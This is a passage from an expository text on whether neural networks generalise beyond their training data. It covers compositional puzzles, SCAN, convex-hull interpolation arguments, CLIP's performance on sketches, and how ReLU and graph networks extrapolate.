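Column addition is a more useful example. Counting those with leading zeros, there are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. But each column involves only two digits, a and b, and a carry c of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. For each case there are two things to work out:

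digit to write = last digit of a + b + c

new carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

Someone who knows these 200 cases can add numbers of any length by repeating the step from right to left, which is a form of composition. A few hundred random ten-digit sums would almost certainly contain every case. But the learner has to divide the sum into the right parts. If it treated the columns as independent, it would ignore the carry and add 47 and 38 to get 75 instead of 85. Children learn about columns and carries at school, whereas a network trained on whole sums has to discover them.

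Barrett and colleagues' picture puzzles test factorisation directly. Each puzzle follows between one and four hidden rules, and each rule combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shade of the shapes increases steadily along a row or column. There are 29 possible rules. The network chooses from eight candidate answers, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

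In one split, Barrett and colleagues trained networks on 16 of the 20 pairs of attributes that can occur together in a puzzle and tested them on the other four. These were out-of-combination cases, because each attribute was familiar but the pair was new. Their best network, which compares pictures pair by pair, scored 27.2%, compared with 46.7% on new puzzles with familiar pairs. Even 27.2% may overstate how well it reasons, because a network given only the eight candidate answers scored 22.4% on the ordinary version of the test.

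Barrett and colleagues then trained the network to identify the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as choose an answer. Its score on the new pairs rose to 51.7%. The puzzles were the same, so the improvement came from training the network on which factors each puzzle contained.

Later networks have done much better on some splits. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) compares seven of them. For each split, the table gives the original network's accuracy when it was not trained to name the rules, and the best score from a later network. No single network achieved all the best scores.

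| What is new in the test puzzles | Original network, 2018 (%) | Best of seven later networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same kinds of puzzle as in training) | 62.6 | 99.1 |
| Values between the training values | 64.4 | 91.6 |
| Pairs of familiar rules | 41.9 | 97.7 |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 27.2 | 93.7 |
| Rules made of familiar parts | 19.0 | 48.8 |
| Any rule about the type of line | 14.4 | 30.1 |
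| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Values beyond the training range | 17.2 | 39.3 |

The splits also differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the later networks have nearly solved the puzzles that combine familiar rules or attributes in new pairs. They do much worse when the rule is new, even if its relation, object and attribute all occurred separately in training. These networks seem to split a puzzle into rules fairly well but have more trouble splitting a rule into its parts.

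### Abstraction

Abstraction means keeping a rule or relation while dropping the particular things it was learned from. Someone who has noticed that the number of shapes goes up along each row can recognise the same pattern when the shapes get darker instead.

The last three rows of the table test this in different ways. The extrapolation split uses the same rules as training, but with sizes and shades beyond the training range. The original network scored 17.2%, compared with 69.3% on new puzzles with familiar values. Training it to name the rules didn't help on this split, and its score fell slightly, to 15.5%.

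Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have been unable to perceive the new values properly, in which case it could have learned the abstract rule and still failed the test. We can't tell from the score alone whether the problem was perception or reasoning.

The test with colour rules for shapes avoids that problem, since the range of values does not change. During training, the network saw colour rules applied to lines and other rules applied to shapes, but no colour rules applied to shapes. It scored 12.5%, the chance level. Barrett and colleagues expected that a person who could apply a logical relation to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. They also pointed out that human abstraction has limits, since people might not be sure what applying the same relation to size means. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract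 Visual Reasoning* (2026) still describes this gap between familiar and unfamiliar puzzles as a central problem in the field.

Results on other puzzles are more encouraging. In one set, also with eight candidate answers, colour stays constant along each row in training but follows a different rule in the test. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that their network solves 80.3% of these test puzzles, compared with 95.9% when the test puzzles are like the training ones. The score falls to 44.7% when both colour and size follow new rules.

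They also tested visual analogies, which show a relation in one kind of feature, such as the type of shape, and ask for the same relation in another, such as the type of line. Each puzzle has four candidate answers, so guessing would score 25%. Their network scored 98% on new combinations of features but 68% on values beyond the training range. Every training puzzle required moving a relation from one kind of feature to another, so the network had practised this sort of abstraction, much as the meta-learning network had practised using new words.

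General-purpose models are harder to assess because nobody controls what they train on. *VRIQ* (2026) gave abstract visual puzzles to models that handle both images and text. Seventeen models below the frontier averaged 26.8%, close to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 70.9% at high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 reached 47.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 41.3%.

The simplest test of abstraction is to judge whether two objects in a picture are the same. Guessing is correct 50% of the time. A network can easily represent this relation if the objects are lined up, by comparing each pixel in one with the matching pixel in the other, using the two-unit formula given earlier for "one or the other but not both". The formula gives zero only if the two pixels match, so if the total over all the pixels is zero, the objects are the same, whatever they look like. It is difficult to learn this comparison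 from labelled pictures, where the objects can appear anywhere.

Convolutional networks have often failed to do so. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, in which networks correctly judged new shapes that resembled the training shapes but tended to misjudge arrows and patterns of lines.

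*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports that two standard designs trained from scratch on random squiggles stayed at chance in telling same from different, even when tested on squiggles. A network that had already trained on matching images with captions, and then trained further on squiggles, averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs. Because these objects differed from squiggles, the network was extrapolating beyond the distribution used for its further training.

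The network learned to compare different features depending on its training examples. When it trained on photographs of objects instead, it scored 100% on new photographs but only 50% on squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues found that such networks tend to compare colour and texture if they can, and learn to compare shape only when the training objects lack both. The network had also been trained earlier on captioned images, which may have included useful comparisons, so this is a less controlled test. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports weaker results for a network of the same type, which did not generalise well to seven of 13 unfamiliar sets of pictures.

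Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, managed without captioned images. They used ten types of shape and kept both the networks and the training pictures the same, changing only the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for weights that give the lowest total loss across all ten types. Their version of meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that give a low loss after one further training step on each type t:

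total loss = sum over t of Lₜ(θ − α × slope of Lₜ at θ)

Here Lₜ is the loss for that type of shape and α is the step size. In each episode, the network takes this step using four to ten labelled pictures and then answers questions about other pictures.

With ordinary training, the networks' accuracy stayed near 50% on most types of shape, even familiar ones. With meta-learning, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on familiar types. Gupta and colleagues then left one type at a time out of training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% for seven of the ten types, and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. The two procedures used identical data, so their results differed because of inductive bias rather than coverage.

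### Substitution

Substitution means putting a new item into an open slot in a known pattern. If you know what "walk twice" means and then learn a new verb, "dax", you can understand "dax twice". *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) makes such patterns explicit by extracting templates with fixed words and open slots from the training data.

The "jump" split of SCAN tests this ability. Training included every command for the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk left", but "jump" appeared only by itself. Lake and Baroni repeated it until it made up about 10% of training, but the best network got only 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. When they held out the longer commands with "turn left" instead, the best network got 90.3% right.

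The difference arises because turning left is also part of other commands, such as "walk left", which means turning left and then walking. The networks had therefore seen the left-turn action in many sequences, but the jumping action only in isolation.

Lake and Baroni also compared the network's activations for different commands, using a measure that equals 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The command closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy gradually, to 38.3% with eight, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A network that applied one rule to every verb would not need so many examples.

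They found something similar in translation. A network trained 1,000 times on "I am daxy" and its French equivalent. It then had to translate eight other sentences with "daxy", such as "you are not daxy", and got only one right. It got all eight right with "tired" in place of "daxy", but "tired" had occurred in 80 different constructions during training.

The fairness of the "jump" test is debatable. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network might have no evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking, and a language could have verbs that behave differently. *Jump to better conclusions* argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers used only familiar words in new combinations, such as "jump around right". It found more evidence of systematic behaviour but still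 concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

Switching to a newer type of network isn't enough to pass the test. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small transformers scored zero on the "jump" split under all four training schedules tested. In the 2023 study, a transformer had an error rate of 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with meta-learning. The meta-learning procedure changed the meanings of words between episodes, so the network repeatedly had to use a word correctly after seeing it only on its own.

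*Pointer Value Retrieval*, a set of tasks from Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), tests substitution with positions instead of words. One version shows four handwritten digits in a square. The answer is the top-right digit if the top-left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. There are ten possible answers, so guessing is right 10% of the time. A network that has learned the rule should handle any digit in any position.

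Two convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy when the training and test pictures came from the same distribution. For the held-out split, Zhang and colleagues removed certain digits from certain positions during training and tested only on the missing arrangements. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right in training, although they did appear elsewhere. The networks still reached 100% on the training pictures, but their test accuracy was below chance.

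The networks did worse than guessing because they had learned a real pattern in the training data. Whenever the top-left digit was 0, the answer was the top-right digit, which was never 1, 2 or 3. The networks learned to rule out those answers, which were the only correct ones in the test.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a version that uses a row of eleven digits instead of pictures. The first digit points to a group of neighbouring digits, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. Using groups of three, they removed every training example whose group was 0, 1 and 2 in any order, and tested only on those. Some training runs failed, but the networks that trained successfully scored 100%.

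This split left out only six of the 1,000 possible groups, so the training data covered the task closely. Copying the answer from a similar group would still have failed, because changing one digit always changes the answer. As with the tile prices, each digit contributes separately to the sum, so a network that learns those contributions can work out the missing cases.

### Finding the factors

Lake and Baroni observe that the training and test commands in SCAN are "quite similar" if they are represented as rules. One such rule is:

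translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

A case outside the training data in its raw form can be inside it once factorised correctly, though finding the factors is the hard part. The phrase "jump twice" never occurred in training, but it is inside the data when treated as a verb and a rule for repeating verbs, because both occurred many times. Similarly, a network may see a pair of identical shapes for the first time, but the difference between the two shapes is zero, as it was for every matching pair in training.

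Much of the difficulty goes away when the factors are built into the system. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that handles a word's role in a sentence separately from its meaning, and does substantially better than other recurrent networks on the "jump" split. *Neuro-symbolic NLP* reports that the Compositional Program Generator, which learns explicit rules for combining words, gets 100% on every SCAN split from just 14 training examples, while the comparable neural network needs nearly 17,000. This shows that a system needs very little data when people have designed it to look for the right kind of rule, but not that ordinary networks can learn the rules.

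Supplying the factors as extra input may not help. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) presents MIRAGE, a system trained on random grammars instead of SCAN commands. It scored 99.59% on SCAN overall and was nearly perfect on every split, including length. When an ordinary transformer that had not been trained to use MIRAGE's library of patterns received it alongside each command, its accuracy fell on the splits that involve new uses of words and rose only slightly on the length split.

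Perception benefits from built-in factors too. A convolutional network reuses its weights across the image, which separates what an object is from where it is, so its designers have solved part of the factorisation problem before training begins. The useful factors for addition or a new grammar are different, and a network designed for images doesn't supply them.

This way of thinking also makes it easier to explain away any result. After a test, someone can usually find factors that put the new case inside the training data, then say that a successful network learned those factors and an unsuccessful one didn't. As with dense sampling, the remedy is to specify the factors before the test and look for evidence of them besides the score. For example, Lake and Baroni compared activations and found low similarity between "jump" and "run", which is evidence, separate from the wrong answers, that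 the network had not learned to treat both words as verbs.

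## Does image recognition stay within its training data?

If networks recognise images by interpolating, new photographs should lie between the training photographs in some measurable sense, and accuracy should drop when they don't. The debate about where new photographs lie has mostly been about whether they fall inside the convex hull of the training photographs. To test for a drop in accuracy, researchers keep certain sizes, styles or combinations out of training.

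### How many points would fill the hull

Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside the hull of the training cases. They begin with points scattered evenly through a ball. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius to a fraction r leaves rᵈ of its volume in d dimensions, so with d = 100, the inner 95% of the radius contains only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of the volume. A new point is therefore almost certain to be near the surface. It lies in the hull only if there are training points on both sides of every flat cut through it, including the one that cuts off only a thin cap of the ball.

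Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem for the number of training points, N, at which new points switch from falling outside the hull to falling inside it:

N = 2^(d/2)/d

For d = 100, this is about ten trillion. However, the theorem is about whether any of the N points lies in the hull of the others, not whether a new point lies in the hull of all N. With fewer points than this, probably none of them does, so a new point is likely to be outside too. With many more, a few of the trillions of points fall inside, but a new point is still very unlikely to.

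Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out the number that applies to a new point. If

N = (d/2x)^(d/2)

then the chance that the new point is inside approaches e^(−x) as d grows. An even chance requires x to be about 0.69, which for d = 100 gives roughly 10⁹³ points. The formula is exact only in the limit, so this is a rough guide, but the correction makes Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion stronger. No dataset could ever be that large.

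Photographs are not scattered evenly through a ball. Balestriero and colleagues also simulated points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through a larger space, which is closer to the manifold hypothesis. The number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the larger space. When the points lay in a flat four-dimensional slice instead, enlarging the surrounding space made no difference. The number of points needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A curved manifold can have very few dimensions and still need a large flat space to contain it, so the manifold hypothesis doesn't imply that new images fall inside the hull.

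### Where real images lie

Balestriero and colleagues then tested three image collections: the MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, the more than one million photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough. They reduced how many numbers represented each image by either cropping it to the centre or shrinking it. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they added numbers and was negligible long before they reached the full image.

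They also examined the 512 activations a network produces for each image. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images inside the hull for random selections of 10, 20 or 30 activations. For comparison, it includes results for the same network before training and for random weighted sums of the pixels.

| Features used | 10 features (%) | 20 features (%) | 30 features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
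| Random weighted sums of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| Activations of a trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

An image inside the hull on all 512 activations would also be inside it on any 30 of them, so for the trained network, at most about 1% of the images can be inside on all 512.

The untrained network gives nearly the same figures as the trained one, so moving test images into this hull is not how training makes recognition possible.

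Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had reported similar results some months earlier. Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the hull of the training images as pixels. For CIFAR-10, every test image was also outside in the 64 activations that a trained network computes just before it chooses a category. Yousefzadeh went on to measure how far outside each image was, by finding the weights that minimise

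‖z − (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ)‖²

where z is the test image, x₁ to xₙ are the training images and the λs are weights, as in the definition of the hull. The result is the point of the hull nearest to the test image. For CIFAR-10, the distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, according to Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*. Random points would have been much farther away.

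Yousefzadeh concludes that image recognition requires extrapolation, but only a moderate amount, within the scope of the training set. Classifying tumours with a network trained on photographs of cats and trucks would be extrapolation outside that scope. This view is closer to Chollet's than it first appears, because "within the scope" seems to mean roughly what others mean by in-distribution. Yousefzadeh does not define the boundary of that scope exactly either, and notes that pixel distances between images are not always meaningful. For example, moving a cat to the other side of a picture changes many pixels.

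Yousefzadeh and Mollick also replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point of the hull, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements are blends of a small number of training images (26 in one example), and most are too vague for a person to identify. The network therefore did much worse on images inside the hull than on images outside it, which suggests that the hull does not mark the limit of what a network can handle.

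The hull can be more informative when the dimensions are few and meaningful. In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) built visual analogies from simple objects that vary in brightness, size and location, and graded the test cases by their distance from the convex region that the training cases cover. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that networks tended to do worse the farther a case was from that region. A technique that makes networks emphasise the relations between objects improved their extrapolation considerably, so performance did not depend on distance alone.

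### Interpolating along the manifold

This is consistent with Chollet's view, since he doesn't claim that new images are weighted averages of old ones. *Deep Learning with Python* compares natural data to a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball, and a network to a tool for uncrumpling it. A straight line between two points on the crumpled sheet leaves the paper, so a path that stays on the paper has to follow its folds. Once the sheet is flat, that path can be a straight line.

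An experiment in the textbook indirectly supports this position, although Chollet uses it to show that networks pick up chance patterns. He trained the small digit network described earlier on images with 784 random numbers appended to their 784 pixels, and compared it with one whose extra inputs were all zero. Random inputs can only increase a new image's distance from the hull, while zeros leave it unchanged. Yet the network with random inputs was only about one percentage point less accurate. The digits themselves were as close to each other as before, and the network had mostly learned to ignore the random inputs.

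Bonnasse-Gahot tried to find the flattened sheet. He trained several networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 activations in its last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder, a second network, to compress those 128 activations into two, four, eight or 16 numbers and then reconstruct them. He fed the reconstructed activations back into the original network. If it classified images as well as before, the smaller set of numbers had kept all the information needed for classification.

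Four to eight numbers were enough, and the more accurate networks tended to need fewer. In this smaller space, most test images were inside the hull of the training images. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts that they are outside it in the full 128 dimensions, as in his earlier two-unit example, but thinks the full space is the wrong one to measure in.

This is weaker evidence for interpolation than it seems. With tens of thousands of training images and only a few dimensions, most new images will fall inside the hull almost regardless of what a network has learned. When Balestriero and colleagues reduced each image to ten random sums of its pixels, between 81% and 89% of test images were inside. The task also partly explains the small number of dimensions. Both collections have ten categories, and ten points always fit in a nine-dimensional flat space, so a network that gathers each category into a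 tight cluster needs few dimensions, however varied the photographs are.

The network has also done most of its processing by the last hidden layer. It has already turned a photograph of an unfamiliar dog into activations that resemble those of other dogs. If it then interpolates among dogs, that explains its final decision, but not how it produced those activations from a new photograph. Even an image that the network mistakes for a cat may lie inside the hull.

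Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding is that an image's distance to the nearest training image predicted classification errors better than hull membership did. He could compare the two in 16 dimensions because about half of the test images were inside the hull. The network was more likely to misclassify isolated images inside the hull, and it usually classified images correctly if they were just outside the hull but close to training images. This fits Barbiero and colleagues' earlier point. The pattern held for several measures of distance, with some exceptions for the weakest networks on CIFAR-10.

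Even this result has two possible explanations. Unfamiliar images may cause errors, as Chollet's account implies. But Bonnasse-Gahot measured distance using the network's own activations, and an image that the network can't clearly assign to one class will tend to produce activations between two clusters, where there are few training images. The distance and the error would then both come from the network's difficulty in telling the classes apart, whether or not the image was unusual.

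As with dense sampling, the manifold reply can be tested only if its defenders choose a measure of closeness in advance. They could then remove the training images closest to the test images, retrain the network and see whether accuracy drops. A controlled version of this test removes a known range of sizes or positions, and a larger version removes whole groups of photographs from a web-scale collection.

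### Unfamiliar sizes and positions

Schott and colleagues tested this under controlled conditions with over 2,000 models, using 17 approaches to learning. The models had to predict properties of objects in pictures, such as size, colour and position. The pictures came from four collections: simple flat shapes, computer-generated objects in coloured rooms, photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger, and generated faces that vary in age, hair colour and how much they smile. Each split used about 30% of the images for training and the rest for testing.

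They scored the answers with

R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the property)

so that perfect answers score 1 and always answering with the overall average scores 0. Compared with a random split, scores generally fell a long way when the test required extrapolation, such as larger objects than in training. They also fell when it required new combinations, such as small squares and large hearts after training on large squares and small hearts. The drops were greatest for the photographs of the robotic finger. Networks that had already trained on ImageNet did somewhat better on those photographs, but they had large drops too.

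Scores also fell on the interpolation split, where the missing values lay between values in the training data. When Schott and colleagues made only one property unfamiliar at a time, the networks still failed to interpolate for the flat shapes and the robotic finger, though not for the coloured rooms. This weakens the simple version of the argument, because these networks perceived poorly even within the range of their training data. A defender could say that the gaps were too wide for the sampling to count as dense, but this is hard to check because Chollet gives no threshold for density.

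The errors had a pattern. Schott and colleagues compared each answer with the average value of the property in training:

r = |answer − training average| ÷ |true value − training average|

Suppose the horizontal positions in training run from 0 to 24, with an average of 12, and a test object is at position 30. If the model predicts 21, r is (21 − 12)/(30 − 12), or 0.5. For most extrapolated values, r was between 0 and 1, so the predictions were too close to the training average. Models with different designs made similar errors. When one property was unfamiliar, the models still predicted the others fairly accurately. For example, a model might predict the wrong size for an unusually large heart but the correct position. The models had therefore partly factorised the pictures into separate properties, but they could not extrapolate each one.

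To locate the problem, Schott and colleagues trained a small network to report the same properties on the same splits, but gave it their true values as numbers instead of a picture. It scored above 0.99 on every split. The task is easy because the network only has to copy its inputs, but the result shows that the image models' difficulty was in extracting the properties from pixels.

The exceptions, the coloured rooms and the generated faces, support the same conclusion. Models handled new combinations and intermediate values fairly well with the rooms, and lost only a little accuracy on these splits with the faces. In the room pictures, the floor, walls and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read the wall's colour from a fixed spot, whatever the other colours are. With the robotic finger, it has to find the finger before it can tell the colour of the object at the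 tip. Networks seem to handle new combinations of factors easily when the picture already keeps those factors separate.

### Sketches and web-scale training data

Schott and colleagues' pictures are simple, and a network trained on hundreds of millions of varied images might cope better. OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in 2021, seemed to. It learned to match images with captions from the web, and it classifies a new image by choosing the best-fitting description, such as "a photo of a dog". Earlier networks trained on ImageNet had done badly on sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object, because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, but CLIP did far better on them.

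It may have done so because the web is full of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using versions of CLIP that they trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. They used a separate CLIP model to measure how similar two images are in content and style. The test sketches often had very similar images in LAION, and 3.1% of them had near duplicates there, compared with 0.04% that had near duplicates in ImageNet.

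Accuracy rose steadily with similarity to the training data. CLIP identified 35% of the test sketches that had no close match in training, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about distance, on a much larger scale and with a similarity measure that doesn't come from the network under test. But a sketch with many close matches may also be more typical and easier to recognise, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the matches helped.

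Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the matches and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million LAION images and added ImageNet. For each test sketch, they deleted every training image that resembled it more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total.

Removing the closest matches from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The model trained without them scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a network trained on ImageNet alone with that score would be expected to reach about 14% on sketches. The closest matches therefore account for about five percentage points of CLIP's advantage, and about 30 points remain without them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of the data had helped CLIP learn more general features.

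That result would be a serious problem for the idea that perception depends on nearby examples, but the experiment controlled only the distance to the nearest training image. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left in many sketches of other animals and objects. CLIP could still learn from these what sketches look like in general.

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the style itself from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases. Natural images preserved fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions had flat or simplified texture, as most sketches, paintings and graphics do. They then trained classifiers to sort the whole collection, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of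 the images placed in a group belonged there.

At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The 2023 study had removed the closest matches to all the test sets from one of its collections, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. The earlier result therefore did not show how well CLIP recognizes images in an unfamiliar style.

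When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images without renditions, it did much worse on sketches and paintings. They concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance came from examples in the same style as the test, and that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles. "Illusion" goes a little far, since they also found that training on one style helps somewhat with the other. The two studies together support a version of the interpolation account in which CLIP needs wide coverage of the relevant style, but not a close match for each image.

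The studies also show that whether a model is extrapolating depends on how "near" is defined. The 2023 model was extrapolating as far as a network trained on ImageNet when measured by distance to the nearest training image, yet it succeeded. It was still within its training distribution in terms of style, because it had seen millions of renditions. The range of styles in training explains its success better than the distance to its nearest example.

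### Unusual views and new combinations

People can usually recognise a chair that is lying on its side. ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and from unusual angles, checks whether networks can too. In a 2023 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, OpenAI's CLIP scored 44.1% on ObjectNet and 63.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The gap was almost the same for the version trained on the full LAION collection.

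The two test sets differ in other ways, so viewpoint may not explain the whole difference. Comparing two of the training sets gives stronger evidence. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added about 1.1 million ImageNet photographs to 200 million LAION images, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 62.1% to 68.7%, while accuracy on ObjectNet went from 44.8% to 44.0%. The extra photographs improved recognition of similar photographs but not of unusual views, as the interpolation account would predict.

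However, removing about 266,000 close matches to ObjectNet from LAION lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%. LAION had few images that were closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet's were, so there was little to remove.

A similar question is whether CLIP can recognise a new combination of object and style, such as a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not answer this in 2023. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) addresses it by controlling which styles, and which pairs of style and object, appear in training. CLIP needed a variety of training styles both to recognise objects in an entirely new style and to recognise familiar objects in a familiar style when the pair was new.

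In some of these set-ups, CLIP did worse on the missing pairs than on a new style. Training on some sketches could therefore leave it worse at recognising the missing ones than training on no sketches. If difficulty simply increased with distance from the training data, the missing pairs should have been easier, since a new pair of familiar parts seems closer to that data than a new style does.

The Pointer Value Retrieval networks described earlier did worse than guessing because they had learned that certain answers never occurred in certain positions. Image recognition networks may fail for a similar reason. If every sketch in training shows one of a few kinds of object, a network can reduce its loss by treating the sketch style as evidence for those objects. It would then be biased against the correct answer for a sketch of anything else. A wider variety of styles might weaken such associations,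 but this explanation would need its own test.

### How hard the usual tests are

Perception looks easier than reasoning partly because researchers usually test it on data similar to the training data. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images come from the same sources as the training images, so a high score shows only that a network can classify more images of the same kind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 2.7% of the images in ImageNet's ordinary test set have near duplicates in its training set. These are too few to explain high scores, but they show how alike the two sets are.

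The contrast between perception and reasoning is smaller when both are tested in the same way. Lake and Baroni's best networks got almost every SCAN command right on a random split, but only about a fifth when the commands were longer than those in training. The accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet alone falls similarly steeply from photographs to sketches. This doesn't show that the two domains are equally hard outside the training data, since there is no common scale for comparing the change from photographs to sketches with the change from short commands to long ones.

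A test set can also become easier when models are trained on broader data. Researchers designed the sketch and painting tests to be out-of-distribution for networks trained only on photographs, but these tests are largely in-distribution for a model trained on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that in several supposedly single-style test sets, at least 5% of the images were in the opposite style, which can inflate a score even when the training data are clean.

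Part of the progress in perception has therefore come from extending the training data to cover more of what people photograph and draw. That may be enough in practice, because most pictures people ask a model to identify resemble something already on the web. But with this broader training data, a high score on sketches no longer shows that a model can recognise objects in a style it has never seen.

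## What decides a network's answer where it has no training data?

A network's inductive bias decides its answer to a case outside its training data. This bias comes from the network's design, how its inputs are encoded, its starting weights and the training procedure. The data alone don't determine the answer, as Marcus's question about what goes with 7 showed.

Researchers have worked out this bias for a few kinds of network. Their results help show whether networks fail outside their training data because the task involves reasoning or because the bias doesn't suit the task.

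### Straight lines beyond the data

The hidden units in the digit network are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the network's input moves in a straight line from the origin out past the training data, each first-layer unit's weighted sum changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, no unit switches on or off again, so the output of a network with one hidden layer also changes at a constant rate.

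Every such network does this eventually, but the last crossing could be very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that trained networks straighten out quickly. At a distance t from the origin in the direction v, a further step of length h changes the output by

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ≈ βh

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and an idealised form of training, in which the network is infinitely wide and each training step is infinitely small. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

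Suppose a network learns y = x² from values of x between −2 and 2. If it continues past x = 2 in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 4, it will predict 36 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. These are smooth functions that need no chain of logical steps, so the failure has nothing to do with reasoning.

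The networks did extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant during training, as the last digit did in Marcus's copying experiment. The type of unit also affected which functions a network could extrapolate. Networks whose units had an S-shaped response extrapolated a target of the same shape if the training range was wide enough, but not other targets. Networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratics with two layers but not with four, because each extra layer raises the power again.

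### Shortest paths and algorithmic alignment

A network that can only extrapolate straight lines may seem useless for reasoning, but some algorithms consist largely of simple sums. One is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other point on a map. It repeats one update:

new distance to u = smallest value of (old distance to v + length of the road from v to u), over all neighbours v

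Each point also keeps its old distance if that is smaller. Suppose the roads are A–B (length 2), A–C (7), B–C (3) and C–D (1), and the routes start at A.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | unknown |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

In round 2, the route to C through B replaces the direct road, and in round 3 this improvement reaches D.

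A graph neural network has a similar structure. It keeps a list of numbers for each point on the map. In each round, a small network combines a point's numbers with those of each neighbour and the length of the road between them, and the graph network then merges the results from all the neighbours. If it merges them by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn to add a distance to a road length, which is a linear function. Many graph networks add the results instead, so the small network has to produce the effect of a minimum itself, which is not linear.

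Xu and colleagues found that the version with the minimum extrapolated well to larger maps, longer roads and unfamiliar layouts, but the version with the sum did not. The choice mattered much less within the training range, where the small network could learn an adequate substitute for the minimum. A good score on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a network will extrapolate.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, had already named this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network with n trainable parts aligns with an algorithm if someone could replace each part with a simple function and get the algorithm. They measure the alignment by a number M:

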